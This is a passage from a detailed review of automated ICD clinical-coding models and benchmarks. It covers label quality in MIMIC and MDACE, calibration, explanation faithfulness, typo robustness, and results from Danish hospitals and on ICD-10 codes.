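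Disagreements over which code to use explain some of the rest. If the hospital recorded one form of anaemia and the MDACE coders chose another, the table shows one unconfirmed code and one new one. But the MDACE coders added only 1,044 codes, so even if each replaced a recorded code, about 890 recorded codes (17% of the total) would still have no counterpart.

Some of the 890 codes are probably unsupported, while others may rest on documents missing from the database. Changes in coding practice may explain others, since the MDACE coders worked at least ten years after the hospital's coders. MDACE suggests this explanation but notes that nobody can verify it without knowing how the original coders worked. The conversion to ICD-9 may have added a few false disagreements, because about 8% of the marked passages had no simple match between the two systems.

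More encouragingly for the benchmark, the discharge summary contained 3,434 of the marked passages (87%), and the other documents contained 500. Even if each of those 500 were the only evidence for a different code, at least 85% of the MDACE coders' codes would have evidence in the summary. That figure excludes the procedures they could not code and the recorded codes they could not confirm.

A second pair of coders re-coded 52 of the stays under the rules for physicians' fees, which differ from those for hospital bills. They were told to mark all the evidence for each code, not just enough to justify it. They assigned an average of 31 codes per stay, and only 28.5% of the evidence they marked came from the discharge summary. The right codes for a patient therefore depend on what the codes are for, and a model trained on hospital billing codes may not suit other uses.

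### How far the MDACE coders agreed with each other

Before the main work, both coders in each pair independently annotated the same three stays. The inpatient pair had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The other pair had 0.24, partly because one coder lacked experience. After the coders discussed their differences, the figures rose to 0.97 and 0.96.

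The initial figures understate how often the coders assigned the same codes, because the measure also counted a disagreement when they marked different passages for the same code. For example, both coders assigned the code for cardiac arrest, but one marked "asystole" in the summary and the other marked "cardiac arrest" in a consultation note. When the codes did differ, they were mainly for symptoms and external causes of injury, which some coders leave out because they are not essential for billing.

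The figures after discussion show that trained coders can usually settle a disagreement, but not that two coders would reach the same answer independently, which is what the benchmark requires of a model. Three stays are also too few to estimate how often coders would disagree across the whole test set.

### Language models as auditors

Newer audits use language models, which can check far more notes than people can. *Data Quality in Clinical Coding* (2025) describes a three-stage system. A language model first extracts possible evidence from the note. A classifier trained on evidence from MIMIC-IV then proposes a code for each passage, and a language model checks whether the code is valid.

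The system flagged about 80% of the notes in MDACE as likely to have missing codes or errors, even though professional coders had assigned the codes and reviewed their disagreements. The figure for CodiEsp, a collection of Spanish clinical cases, was 86%. Correcting the errors improved PLM-ICD's precision by 4% and its recall by 7%, in relative terms.

The 80% is the share of notes with at least one suspected fault, not the share of wrong codes. If faults occurred at random, an average of 1.6 per note would leave only 20% of notes without any. For stays with about 11 codes each, 1.6 faults is substantial, but most codes still pass the check. Some suspected faults may also be disputed choices, such as a symptom code that the MDACE coders deliberately omitted.

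The measured effect on PLM-ICD is fairly small. The model had a micro F1 of 48% in Motzfeldt and colleagues' test on MDACE notes, and gains of this size would raise that to between 50% and 51%. If this result holds for other data, correcting the codes would help, but most of the model's errors would remain.

Abu Dayeh, Jabeen and Beyan, in *Evidence-Grounded LLM Validation of MIMIC-IV ICD Labels*, looked for the opposite fault: recorded codes that the summary does not support. They gave DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, 10,000 summaries from MIMIC-IV, each with five to ten ICD-10 diagnosis codes. For every recorded code, the model had to decide whether the summary supported it and quote the evidence. It could also suggest a better code from the same category.

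In one reported example, the recorded codes include lung cancer, but the summary mentions only a follow-up after an oncology consultation and a planned tumour board meeting. The diagnosis may well be correct, but a model trained on such notes could learn to predict lung cancer from any mention of an oncology visit.

Abu Dayeh and colleagues then trained and tested the six models from the 2023 replication on the original codes and on two revised sets. Removing the unsupported codes raised micro F1 for all six. When DeepSeek's suggestions also replaced some of the remaining codes, micro F1 was higher than with the original codes for LAAT and MultiResCNN but lower for the plain convolutional network and the recurrent network. The researchers suggest that the more specific replacements left fewer examples of each code to learn from.

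Abu Dayeh and colleagues conclude that existing models perform better than previously reported. This is true in a limited sense, since a model should not lose points for missing a code that the summary gives no reason to assign. But removing the codes that are hardest to find would raise scores even if the models had learned nothing new. Each model was trained and tested on the revised codes, so the higher scores could reflect better learning, an easier test, or both. No one had checked DeepSeek's judgements by hand, which Abu Dayeh and colleagues list as future work.

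The order of the models hardly changed. PLM-ICD and LAAT still led, and the recurrent and plain convolutional networks still came last. CAML moved ahead of MultiResCNN. Faults in the codes therefore seem to affect the scores more than the ranking of the main designs.

### Differences between competent coders

Coders would still disagree about some codes even if every mistake were corrected. Shing and colleagues measured this disagreement on 110 outpatient notes that two teams had coded independently. The average Jaccard score between the teams was 73%. Clinical coders then audited every code, and removing the ones they judged indefensible raised the score only to 77%.

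Shing and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to coding style, meaning a consistent policy on what to code and how much documentation to require. They tested this by describing each dataset's style to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 before it coded the notes. The description used scales from 1 to 5 for choices such as how many of the patient's problems to code. On four sets of outpatient codes, adding the description raised the average F1 per note by 15 to 26 points.

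On MIMIC-IV summaries, however, adding a description of coding style lowered F1 from 48.8% to 46.1%. Even a description derived from each summary's own recorded codes gave only 47.9%. Shing and colleagues suspect that their scales, designed for outpatient visits with an average of 2.3 codes, are too coarse for hospital stays, which average 14.5. Another possible explanation is that some codes are supported only elsewhere in the patient's record, since a description of style can't supply a diagnosis that the summary omits.

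The MIMIC-IV coders were inclusive, averaging 4.5 out of 5 for the range of problems they coded. Yet F1 fell to 38.4% when every scale was set to 5, meaning that Claude was instructed to code every documented problem and infer others from drugs and test results. Some of the extra codes were presumably wrong, and others may have been valid codes that the hospital had left out, but F1 counts both as errors.

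It is also unclear how much of the difference between the two outpatient teams comes from policy. Their average style profiles were almost identical, but they disagreed on about a quarter of the codes. Shing and colleagues attribute this to a limit of their scales. Coders may instead sometimes choose more or less at random between two defensible codes. Having the same coders recode the same notes some months later would help to distinguish the two explanations.

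### Whether the benchmark has a ceiling

*Symphony for Medical Coding*, a 2026 paper from the software company Corti, argues that disagreement between coders sets a practical upper limit on F1. The argument is sound for a model that only follows the coding rules, since such a model could not match a list of codes that expert coders would not reproduce. The limit is hard to quantify, however, because the available comparisons give widely different values when converted to F1.

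| Comparison | Notes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Ganapathi's coders with the recorded codes | 508 MIMIC-III summaries | 19% |
| MDACE coders with the recorded codes | 302 MIMIC-III stays | 55% |
| The same, without the procedure codes that lacked operative notes | 302 MIMIC-III stays | 61% |
| Two teams of coders with each other | 110 outpatient notes | about 84% |
| The same, after the removal of indefensible codes | 110 outpatient notes | about 87% |

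Kim and Ganapathi's figure is too low to be an upper limit. They hired two experienced coders, who saw only the summaries and had to pick codes from a list of 4,075 on a web page. The coders' recall was 12.1% and their precision 47.7%, so they chose only four or five codes per summary. They spent about 30 hours on the task over a week, or at most seven minutes per summary if each worked the full 30 hours. Kim and Ganapathi acknowledge that this baseline could be improved.

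The outpatient figures are probably too high for MIMIC-III, because coders have less to disagree about in a short visit with two or three codes. Both teams also worked from the same notes, so codes supported by other documents could not lower their agreement.

The MDACE figure comes closest to the benchmark's own task. The MDACE coders reached 55% on part of the same test set, and the published full-code scores of PLM-ICD and CoLa-ICD are both higher. A trained model can outscore a careful outside coder because it has learned the Boston hospital's coding habits, including which codes to guess when the summary gives little information. The highest possible score for a model may therefore well be higher than the score of a perfect reader who follows the coding rules.

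Faults in the recorded codes don't explain all of the models' errors either. Corti's system, Symphony, read all the notes for each MDACE stay together, because codes were often missing when the company evaluated single notes. It chose from a restricted list of codes and had an F1 of 58% against the MDACE coders' codes. A strong system should do much better than this on codes that professionals had matched to evidence if faulty codes were the main reason for low scores. MDACE has faults too, but the corrections in *Data Quality in Clinical Coding* changed PLM-ICD's scores by only a few percent.

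Current evidence doesn't support any single number as a ceiling. The best published score shows that a model can reach at least 62%, and the audits make it very unlikely that an honest reader of the summaries could get near 100%. Above roughly 60%, a gain could come from better reading or from closer imitation of the hospital's coders, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

A better estimate would require several coders to code the same stays independently, without seeing the recorded codes and using the rules in force at the time. They would also have to note which codes the summary supports. At 2.5 charts an hour, 300 stays would take each coder 120 hours, which is feasible for a research project. The missing operative notes are a harder problem, because only the hospital could supply them.

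## Tests of confidence, explanations and robustness on the same notes

A model's agreement with the recorded codes does not show whether its probabilities indicate which predictions are likely to be wrong, whether it relied on relevant text, or whether harmless changes to a note would alter its predictions. The evidence on explanations is the most detailed, and there is the least evidence on robustness.

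Two models with the same F1 can differ in confidence, explanations and robustness. Suppose each predicts ten codes for a patient and gets six right. One gives the right codes a probability of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.4, so a coder can see which to check. The other gives all ten 0.9. One model may also predict heart failure because the summary states it, while the other does so because the patient takes a diuretic. A model that relies on the diuretic will go wrong on patients who take the drug for another reason.

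### Calibration on the two tests

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose a model reads 1,000 notes. In 100 of them it gives heart failure a probability of 0.80, and the coders recorded the code in 60. In the other 900 it gives 0.02, and the coders recorded the code in nine, or 1%. The model is overconfident by 20 percentage points in the first group and by 1 point in the second. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of notes:

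0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 points.

To measure a model's calibration error, researchers sort its predicted probabilities into bins and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of notes that have the code. *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings* did this in 2024 with 20 bins, on the top-50 test and the clean split. The first of two training stages ended when micro F1 on the validation notes stopped improving. The second used a learning rate 100 times lower and ended when the calibration error stopped improving.

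The table gives the errors in percentage points. The Longformer version reads up to 8,192 tokens at once. The chunk version reads overlapping pieces of 512 tokens and, for each code, keeps the highest probability from any piece. Joint training adds the task of estimating how common each code is in a group of notes.

| Model | Micro F1, clean split (%) | Error, top-50 test | Error, clean split | Error, rarest tenth of clean-split codes | Error, most frequent tenth |
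|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 512 tokens only, no synonyms | 44.5 | 3.8 | 0.22 | 0.009 | 1.52 |
| Longformer with synonyms | 60.9 | 2.7 | 0.14 | 0.018 | 0.68 |
| Chunks with synonyms | 60.3 | 2.8 | 0.16 | 0.019 | 0.77 |
| Chunks with synonyms and joint training | 60.4 | 2.6 | 0.16 | 0.018 | 0.78 |

Synonyms improved calibration as well as F1. Without them, the Longformer version's calibration error on the most frequent codes rose from 0.68 to 1.66 points. Joint training made little difference.

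The errors are small, especially on the clean split, mostly because each code is absent from most notes. A program that gave every code a probability of zero would have an average error equal to the codes' average frequency, about 12 points on the top-50 test and 0.40 on the clean split. The best models' errors are about a fifth of that on the top-50 test and a third on the clean split. A model with an average error of 2.6 points can also be seriously overconfident where it matters. The model in the heart failure example had an error of 2.9 points and was wrong in 40 of the 100 notes where it gave the code a probability of 0.80.

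### Rare codes and missing codes

The weakest model in the table has the lowest error on rare codes. Codes in the rarest tenth have between one and four cases among the 8,734 test notes, so a program that always predicted zero for them would have an error of 0.011 to 0.046 points. The better models' error of 0.018 points is within that range, so a low error here is no evidence that a model can recognise a rare disease.

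The test set also cannot show whether a particular high probability is right. To check a probability of 0.5 for one code, a researcher needs many notes in which the model gave that code about 0.5, and there will rarely be enough for a code with two cases. Pooling the rare codes would provide more notes, but overconfidence on some codes could then cancel out underconfidence on others.

Missing codes cause a different problem, because models learn how often coders record a diagnosis. If coders record a clearly stated diagnosis 74% of the time, a probability of 0.74 is perfectly calibrated by this measure. A probability of 0.99 has an error of 25 points, even though it is much closer to the share of these patients who have the condition. A calibrated probability on this benchmark is the chance that the Boston coders recorded the code, so a hospital should not read it as the chance that the patient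 has the condition.

In *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, Mimori (2020) objects that calibration measures in medicine generally also treat the label as the truth and ignore disagreement between experts. The paper's alternative, tested on medical images, uses several experts' labels for each case, but MIMIC-III has only one list of recorded codes per stay.

These errors are hard to interpret, and hypertension (code 401.9) is an example. On the clean split, the jointly trained model had a precision of 76.7% and a recall of 85.2% for this code, so it predicted the code about 11% more often than the coders recorded it. The researchers suggest that the model overestimates the code because it is common. But Searle and colleagues' audit suggests that coders left it out of some stays, so some of the extra predictions may be correct. Even a calibrated model can predict a code too often, because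 every probability above the threshold counts as a full prediction.

Adding up a model's probabilities for a code gives better evidence of miscalibration, because the total should equal the number of recorded cases. For groups of notes from the top-50 test, the jointly trained model's totals differed from the true share of notes with a code by 1.5 percentage points on average. The error was 1.9 points when its predictions were counted instead, and 1.05 points when a small network was trained to correct the totals. Anyone who uses a model to count diseases should apply such a correction and check it on local data.

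### Correcting probabilities and withholding predictions

Developers can also correct each code's probabilities separately after training. *Automated Clinical Coding for Outpatient Departments* (2023) did this by comparing a model's raw probabilities with the recorded codes on a development set. Calibration error fell for 73% of the codes, and the average fell from 0.083 to 0.076 points. The correction made it easier to separate confident from doubtful predictions, but it lowered recall at 5 and the average F1 per note. The study used outpatient notes from another source. On MIMIC-III, the method would have few examples to learn from for the rarest codes, which have about one validation case each.

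A more practical test is whether a model makes fewer errors when it withholds its least certain answers. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, using the 50 most frequent ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV. They ranked the notes by uncertainty, removed up to half of them and measured micro F1 on the rest. They scored the ranking on a scale where 0 is no better than removing notes at random and 1 is the best possible order.

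The best method scored 0.34. It combined the ambiguity of the model's probabilities with a measure of how much the note differed from the training notes. A simple confidence score from the model's output reached 0.25. Monte Carlo dropout, a common method, runs the model several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. It scored between −0.04 and −0.23, so removing notes at random would have worked better.

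Vazhentsev and colleagues also withheld individual codes instead of whole notes. Withholding the least certain 10% of decisions raised micro F1 well above the level reached by withholding whole notes, but withholding many more made it drop sharply. They attribute the drop to poor calibration of individual codes, which meant that using the same cut-off for every code discarded too many correct predictions of some codes. Plain accuracy depends mostly on easy negatives and kept improving, so it did not reveal the problem.

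### A physician's ratings of CAML's explanations

CAML's attention weights can show which passage most influenced each prediction. In 2018, Mullenbach and colleagues tested these passages on a random sample of 100 predicted codes from the full-code test. For each code, four methods each picked a four-word phrase, which was shown with five words of context on either side. One physician, who did not know which method had produced which snippet, marked those that adequately explained the code.

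| Method | Informative | Of these, highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Matching with the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Plain convolutional network | 36 | 13 |

CAML's attention did about as well as simple word matching, and more than half of its snippets did not satisfy the physician. The sample favoured matching because Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases where no phrase in the note shared a word with the code's description, which make up about 12% of the note-and-code pairs in the test set. Counting those cases as failures would lower matching's success rate from 48% to about 42%, but CAML's success rate on them is unknown. With one rater and 100 codes, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

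For "systolic heart failure, unspecified", CAML picked a passage about heart valves. Matching picked a sentence about normal systolic pressure in the pulmonary artery, which shares a word with the code but doesn't support it. Logistic regression found the best evidence, "systolic dysfunction with ef of seen on recent echo". The ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) is missing after "of" because the 2018 data preparation deleted the number.

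The matching method doesn't use the model, yet the physician approved of its snippets as often as CAML's. His approval therefore can't show that a snippet reflects how a model reached its prediction.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what the model used. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) measured both in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, on 61 discharge summaries for which *MDACE* provides evidence marked by coders. They trained each variant of the model, PLM-CA, ten times.

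To measure plausibility, they calculated the F1 score between the tokens an explanation highlighted and those the coders had marked. To measure faithfulness, they masked tokens and recorded how far the code's probability fell. If masking the highlighted tokens lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.16, a relative drop of 80%, this suggests that the model depended on them. If masking the other tokens causes a large drop, the explanation has left out something important.

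They compared three ways of scoring tokens. One uses the attention weights, and another uses the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in each token. Their own method, AttInGrad, multiplies the two, so a token scores highly only if it scores highly on both. Some versions of the model were also trained on the evidence that coders had marked. Token masking trained the model to make the same predictions with about 90% of the input hidden.

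| Training | Explanation method | Overlap F1 (%) | Codes with nothing highlighted (%) | Drop from masking top words (higher is better) | Drop from masking other words (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes only | Attention | 36.6 | 21.1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Codes and marked evidence | Attention | 42.2 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Codes only | Gradient | 31.6 | 9.5 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Codes only | AttInGrad | 41.5 | 3.0 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
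| Codes only, with token masking | AttInGrad | 41.9 | 2.8 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Codes and marked evidence | AttInGrad | 43.0 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

AttInGrad's explanations for a model trained without marked evidence were about as plausible as attention's explanations for a model trained with it. This matters because marked evidence is expensive and each new coding system needs its own. Token masking added only 0.4 points, so almost all of the gain came from the scoring method. The method still used marked evidence in 60 validation summaries to choose the cut-off for highlighting.

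Training on marked evidence raised attention's overlap F1 by 5.6 points, but the drop from masking the words outside the explanation also rose, from 0.29 to 0.42. The explanations looked better to a coder but left out more of what the model used. This finding is uncertain because the masking result varied widely between training runs and masking scores are hard to compare across models. It is still a good reason not to choose an explanation method on plausibility alone.

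Another weakness of attention is that it often gave high weights to punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits, which make up 32.2% of the tokens in the test summaries but only 5.8% of the marked evidence. Edin and colleagues suspect that the language model stores information about the surrounding text at these positions, so a highlighted comma may reflect what the model used and still be useless to a coder. Setting these tokens' scores to zero raised attention's overlap F1 from 36.5% to 40.2%.

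An overlap of about 42% understates how useful the explanations are. The coders marked only enough evidence to justify each code, so a model loses precision if it highlights a second mention of hypertension. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) applied a looser measure to the same summaries and found that the best model highlighted at least one token the coders had marked in roughly 80% of cases. Two of the researchers then checked the explanations with no overlap and judged that 46% of them meant the same as the coders' evidence. Counting those as matches would bring the total to nearly 90%, though the two had only basic medical knowledge and compared the phrases without their context.

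### Explanations for wrong predictions

A coder needs explanations most when the model is wrong, and the tests cover that situation poorly. Attention without marked evidence had an overlap F1 of 39.6% for codes the model correctly predicted and 27.7% for codes it missed, and it highlighted nothing for 47% of the missed codes. In normal use, however, a coder never sees an explanation for a missed code, because the software doesn't suggest the code.

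Coders who use a model also see its wrong suggestions. Beckh and colleagues point out that researchers can't readily evaluate the explanations for these suggestions, because the coders who annotated the notes marked no evidence for codes they didn't assign. Edin and colleagues warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation could persuade a coder to accept a wrong code. Researchers could test this by showing coders wrong suggestions with and without explanations and counting how many they accept.

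A model's confidence is little help in judging its explanation. In Beckh and colleagues' results for the model trained on marked evidence, the average probability was 0.61 when the highlighted text matched the coders' evidence exactly, 0.69 when it matched partly and 0.47 when it didn't match at all. Probabilities varied so much within each group that a coder could not take a high one as a sign that the highlighted text was right.

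Some explanations suggest that the model uses shortcuts. It highlighted "ACE", part of the name of a class of blood-pressure drugs, along with "hypertension", and the antiviral drug acyclovir along with "shingles". For a depression code, it also highlighted "anxiety". Such associations can help on the benchmark when a summary is vague, but doctors also prescribe ACE inhibitors for heart failure, so a model that relied on the drug name could assign a hypertension code to a patient who was never diagnosed with it.

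### Typos and other changes to the notes

Raja and Tuwani (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, added typos to summaries from the top-50 test. They inserted, deleted or swapped letters, or replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. They chose the words at random in one version of the experiment, and in the other they used the model's gradients to find the words that mattered most. The model was a plain convolutional network, and the summaries averaged about 1,400 tokens.

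| Words with typos | Precision at 5, random words | Precision at 5, most influential words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.592 | 0.549 |
| 20 | 0.574 | 0.462 |
| 30 | 0.567 | 0.377 |

With 30 typos in random words, the average number of correct codes among the top five fell from 3.1 to 2.8. Ordinary typing errors would probably do less harm, because the program tried every possible typo for each word and kept the most damaging one. When the typos were in the most influential words, the average fell to 1.9. Finding those words requires access to the model and the recorded codes, so this test resembles sabotage more than a doctor's hurried typing. The drop still shows how much the network depended on a few words. In one summary, misspelling "tracheostomy" and a few other words reduced the number of correct codes among the top five from four to one.

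This network treated each word as a unit, so it read any misspelling outside its vocabulary as an unknown word. Newer models split words into pieces and may recover part of the meaning, though Raja and Tuwani expect typos to disrupt the pieces too. Beckh and colleagues found a related failure in PLM-CA. It split the capitalized word "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" into nine fragments, and neither of the two versions they examined highlighted the relevant ones. Converting notes to lower case would be an easy precaution. Abbreviations caused less trouble, and the models correctly picked out both "GERD" and "gastroesophageal reflux".

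Edin and colleagues' masking tests come closest to removing evidence from a note. The large drops in probability are reassuring, since a model should stop predicting a code when its evidence is gone. But Edin and colleagues masked the words that the explanation method ranked highest, which may differ from the evidence a coder would cite. A stricter test would delete every passage that supports a diagnosis and check whether the model still predicts its code.

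None of the experiments described here reverses a finding in a note, for example by changing "she had no heart failure" to "she had heart failure" and comparing the two probabilities. *DARE* (2023) examines the related question of whether explanations stay the same after small changes to the text, on three datasets including MIMIC-III.

### Patient groups

The studies discussed here don't compare scores by sex, age or ethnicity. The nearest substitute is the breakdown by ICD-9 chapter in the 2024 calibration study, because some chapters apply only to certain patients. On the clean split, micro F1 was 67.4% for circulatory diseases, 59.9% for conditions of newborns, 47.9% for mental disorders and 40.0% for complications of pregnancy and childbirth. The pregnancy and childbirth score is based on only 33 recorded codes in the test set.

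These differences reflect how common the codes are and how doctors write about them, so they can't show whether a model codes the same disease less reliably in one group than in another. MIMIC-III includes patients' sex, age and ethnicity, so researchers could compare recall for a common code such as heart failure across groups. They would also have to audit a sample of the notes, because a model that copied coders' omissions for one group could look equally accurate for both.

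## Comparisons with human coders and results from other hospitals

Published accuracy figures for human coders are much higher than any model's scores on MIMIC data. But professional coders who worked on the Boston hospital's records matched its recorded codes no better than PLM-ICD does, so the published figures are a poor standard for judging models. Results from other hospitals are more useful for judging how a model would do in practice. They vary widely with the patients, the level of detail in the codes and whether the model was trained on local notes.

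### Why the human figures look so much better

Gan and colleagues compared the six models from the 2023 replication with reports on British coders. None of the models got more than 1.1% of stays exactly right on any of the three MIMIC datasets, while the coders got 54% of cases right in one report and 67.5% in another. On individual codes, PLM-ICD had a Jaccard score of 44% on the clean split, while a 2012 review by Burns and colleagues of 32 British studies found a median accuracy of 83.2% for human coders. Gan and colleagues conclude that PLM-ICD is at best half as good as an average human coder.

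The accuracy figures for human coders are uncertain. The 54% comes from only 50 cases, so the true rate could be between about 40% and 67%. Gan and colleagues also cite no source for the 54%. The 67.5% is a monthly average from a 2020 project by Abdulla and colleagues to improve coding in one haematology department. In the 32 studies, accuracy ranged from 50% to 98%.

Exact match also falls sharply as the number of codes per case rises. In the earlier calculation, 95% accuracy on each of 16 independent codes gave an exact match of 44%. The table extends that calculation and assumes that nobody adds a wrong code.

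| Accuracy on each code | Exact match, 2 codes | Exact match, 4 codes | Exact match, 16 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 56% | 32% | 1% |
| 85% | 72% | 52% | 7% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 44% |

If each code is assigned with 75% accuracy, the exact match rate is 1% for stays with 16 codes and 56% for cases with two. A difference in the number of codes could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the models and the British coders, even if both were equally accurate on each code. Gan and colleagues don't report how many codes the British cases had.

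Definitions of accuracy differ too. Some of the 32 studies compared only the first three digits of each code, and most compared four. PLM-ICD's Jaccard score rises to 46.2% with four digits and 52.8% with three. Accuracy in an audit is often the share of codes that the auditor accepts, which is more lenient than the Jaccard score. Suppose a coder assigns ten codes and an auditor replaces two of them. The coder's accuracy is 80%, but the Jaccard score is 8/12, or 67%.

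British coders also work under different rules and can usually consult more of the record than the discharge summary, which was all the models had. An auditor can check the coders' work against the documents they used.

The coders who re-coded 302 Boston stays for *MDACE* offer a closer comparison. Their agreement with the hospital, given earlier as F1, is equivalent to a pooled Jaccard score of 38%, or about 44% without the procedure codes they could not assign. This shows that even a careful professional would fall far short of 83% on this test. PLM-ICD also scores 44%, but that doesn't show it codes as well as a professional, because its score is an average over a different set of stays and the model had learned the hospital's habits from tens of thousands of examples.

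### A hospital-wide model in Denmark

MIMIC-III covers only intensive-care patients at one hospital. In a 2026 study, Edin and colleagues trained PLM-CA on 5.8 million records of 1.8 million patients from hospitals in eastern Denmark. The records date from 2006 to 2016 and cover all specialties except adult psychiatry. The model's inputs were clinical notes, medications and laboratory results, and the researchers tested it on 270,000 other patients.

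Most of their results are for ICD-10 categories, such as E11 for type 2 diabetes, rather than the most detailed codes. The scores in the table are percentages.

| Training patients | Codes | Micro F1 | Macro F1 | Exact match | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Categories | 59.9 | 25.6 | 37.0 | 88.7 |
| 100,000 | Categories | 61.7 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 200,000 | Categories | 65.8 | 30.5 | 47.3 | 93.0 |
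| 500,000 | Categories | 69.0 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 94.4 |
| 1 million | Categories | 70.1 | 43.6 | 52.0 | 94.9 |
| 1.8 million | Categories | 71.8 | 47.3 | 54.6 | 95.5 |
| 1 million | Detailed codes | 54.6 | 10.1 | 33.2 | 86.0 |

More data helped throughout, and it helped macro F1 most, which suggests that rarer categories gained the most. But the gains in micro F1 slowed. The first tenfold increase in patients added 9.1 points, and going from 500,000 to 1.8 million added 2.8. Moving from categories to detailed codes cost far more than that. With a million training patients, micro F1 fell by 15.5 points and macro F1 by more than three-quarters. (The figure 54.6% appears twice in the table by coincidence, once as an exact match and once as a micro F1.)

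Danish cases have about two codes each, compared with 14 in MIMIC by the researchers' count, so an exact match is easier to achieve and the 54.6% is not directly comparable with 1.1%. The short lists also explain much of the 95.5% recall at 10, since a stay with 16 recorded codes could reach at most 62.5%. The researchers removed records with more than 10,000 characters of notes, or roughly 1,600 words. The median MIMIC-III summary has about 1,400 words, so the same rule would remove a large share of the benchmark.

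Edin and colleagues conclude that the model could automate coding for about half of cases, with human review. But a hospital doesn't know in advance which half, so someone has to check every case unless the model's confidence can separate the ones it codes correctly from the others. Two of the researchers, including Edin, work for Corti, which sells medical coding software.

Scores also varied widely between specialties. The median department's micro F1 ranged from 53% in child and adolescent psychiatry to 91% in clinical neurophysiology, where patients typically arrive with a suspected diagnosis that a standard test confirms or rules out. Many surgical specialties also scored well. Geriatrics, nephrology and neurology, whose patients tend to have several diseases at once, scored poorly. Intensive-care patients are more like these patients, so a MIMIC score may understate how well a similar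 model would do in a clinic for planned procedures.

Infectious disease was also difficult because the rule for uncertain diagnoses differs between inpatients and outpatients, and the model had no information about which type each patient was.

### What the Danish coders left out

Secondary diagnoses had much lower scores than primary ones. Among categories with more than 1,000 training cases, average F1 was above 0.7 for mainly primary diagnoses and below 0.5 for those that were secondary more than 80% of the time. Edin and colleagues suspected that the coders had left out many secondary diagnoses, so they examined three conditions in detail.

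For each one, they lowered the decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, or to 0.05 for suicide-related behaviour. They then read 50 randomly chosen cases that the model had flagged but the coders had not coded.

| | Suicide-related behaviour | Overweight and obesity | Hypertension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the coders recorded | 389 | 4,870 | 23,510 |
| Share the model found, usual threshold | 21.3% | 52.8% | 61.3% |
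| Share the model found, lower threshold | 64.5% | 78.6% | 86.0% |
| Flagged cases without a code | 917 | 6,551 | 25,529 |
| Flagged cases that held up, of 50 | 86% | 76% | 74% |

The 74% for hypertension counts only notes that explicitly mention it. Another 10% of the patients were taking blood-pressure drugs without a stated diagnosis. The paper summarises these checks inconsistently. The abstract puts the share of flagged cases that deserved a code at 76% to 86%, while the introduction puts the share the model got right at 66% to 72%. The breakdown for suicide-related behaviour doesn't quite add up to 86% either. With 50 cases per condition, a result of 76% is compatible with a true rate of about 62% to 86%, so the inconsistency matters less than the small samples.

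If 74% of the flagged hypertension cases were real, which is the low end of that range, the coders left out about 18,900 cases and recorded 23,510. As in Boston, some of those omissions may have been correct.

The model often identified the right evidence for suicide-related behaviour, such as an explicit mention of an attempt, but still gave the code a low probability. It had apparently learned both to recognise these cases and that coders seldom record them. Lowering the threshold recovers many of these cases, but each code needs its own threshold, and setting it requires reliable labels.

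These omission rates probably don't apply to Boston. Danish hospitals are paid mainly for primary diagnoses and procedures, and suicide-related codes don't affect payment. Medical secretaries did the coding there until 2016. American hospitals employ specialist coders and have more to gain from recording secondary diagnoses.

The researchers also found the opposite problem with heart failure. The coders had recorded it in 7,454 cases, and the model gave it a probability below 0.2 in 1,312 of them. In a sample of 50 of these low-probability cases, 62% had no clear evidence of heart failure in the text. Where documentation was routinely incomplete, the model had learned to predict codes from administrative details in the note, such as those that identify the specialty. This shortcut raises the model's score at the hospitals that supplied the data but could easily fail elsewhere.

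### ICD-10 and newer notes from Boston

American hospitals have used ICD-10 since October 2015, so a model trained only on MIMIC-III cannot produce the codes they now need. Gan and colleagues count about 139,000 possible diagnosis and procedure codes in ICD-10, compared with 17,800 in ICD-9, and the MIMIC-IV stays coded in ICD-10 use less than a fifth of them. Nguyen and colleagues found that half of the ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV are each assigned to three summaries or fewer. In their split, 6.3% of the codes appear only in the test set, so a classifier has no training examples of them.

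PLM-ICD nonetheless scores similarly across the datasets. The F1 scores and mean average precision below come from the 2023 replication, as reprinted by Liu and Nguyen, and the Jaccard scores come from Gan and colleagues. All are percentages.

| PLM-ICD | MIMIC-III, clean split | MIMIC-IV, ICD-9 | MIMIC-IV, ICD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 | 59.6 | 62.6 | 58.5 |
| Macro F1 | 26.6 | 29.8 | 21.1 |
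| Mean average precision | 64.6 | 68.0 | 61.9 |
| Jaccard score, full codes | 44.0 | 46.8 | 42.1 |
| Jaccard score, first three digits | 52.8 | 55.2 | 51.2 |

These results leave out codes that occur fewer than ten times. With all of the roughly 26,000 ICD-10 codes included, PLM-ICD's micro F1 was 57.0% and its macro F1 only 4.9%, though the data for that test was prepared differently.

The similar scores are good evidence that the method works with ICD-10, but only weak evidence about other hospitals, because the notes come from the same institution and the researchers retrained the model on each dataset. ICD-10 also changes every year, and countries have their own versions and rules. Australian coders, for example, must list an anaesthetic code directly after the procedure it belongs to.

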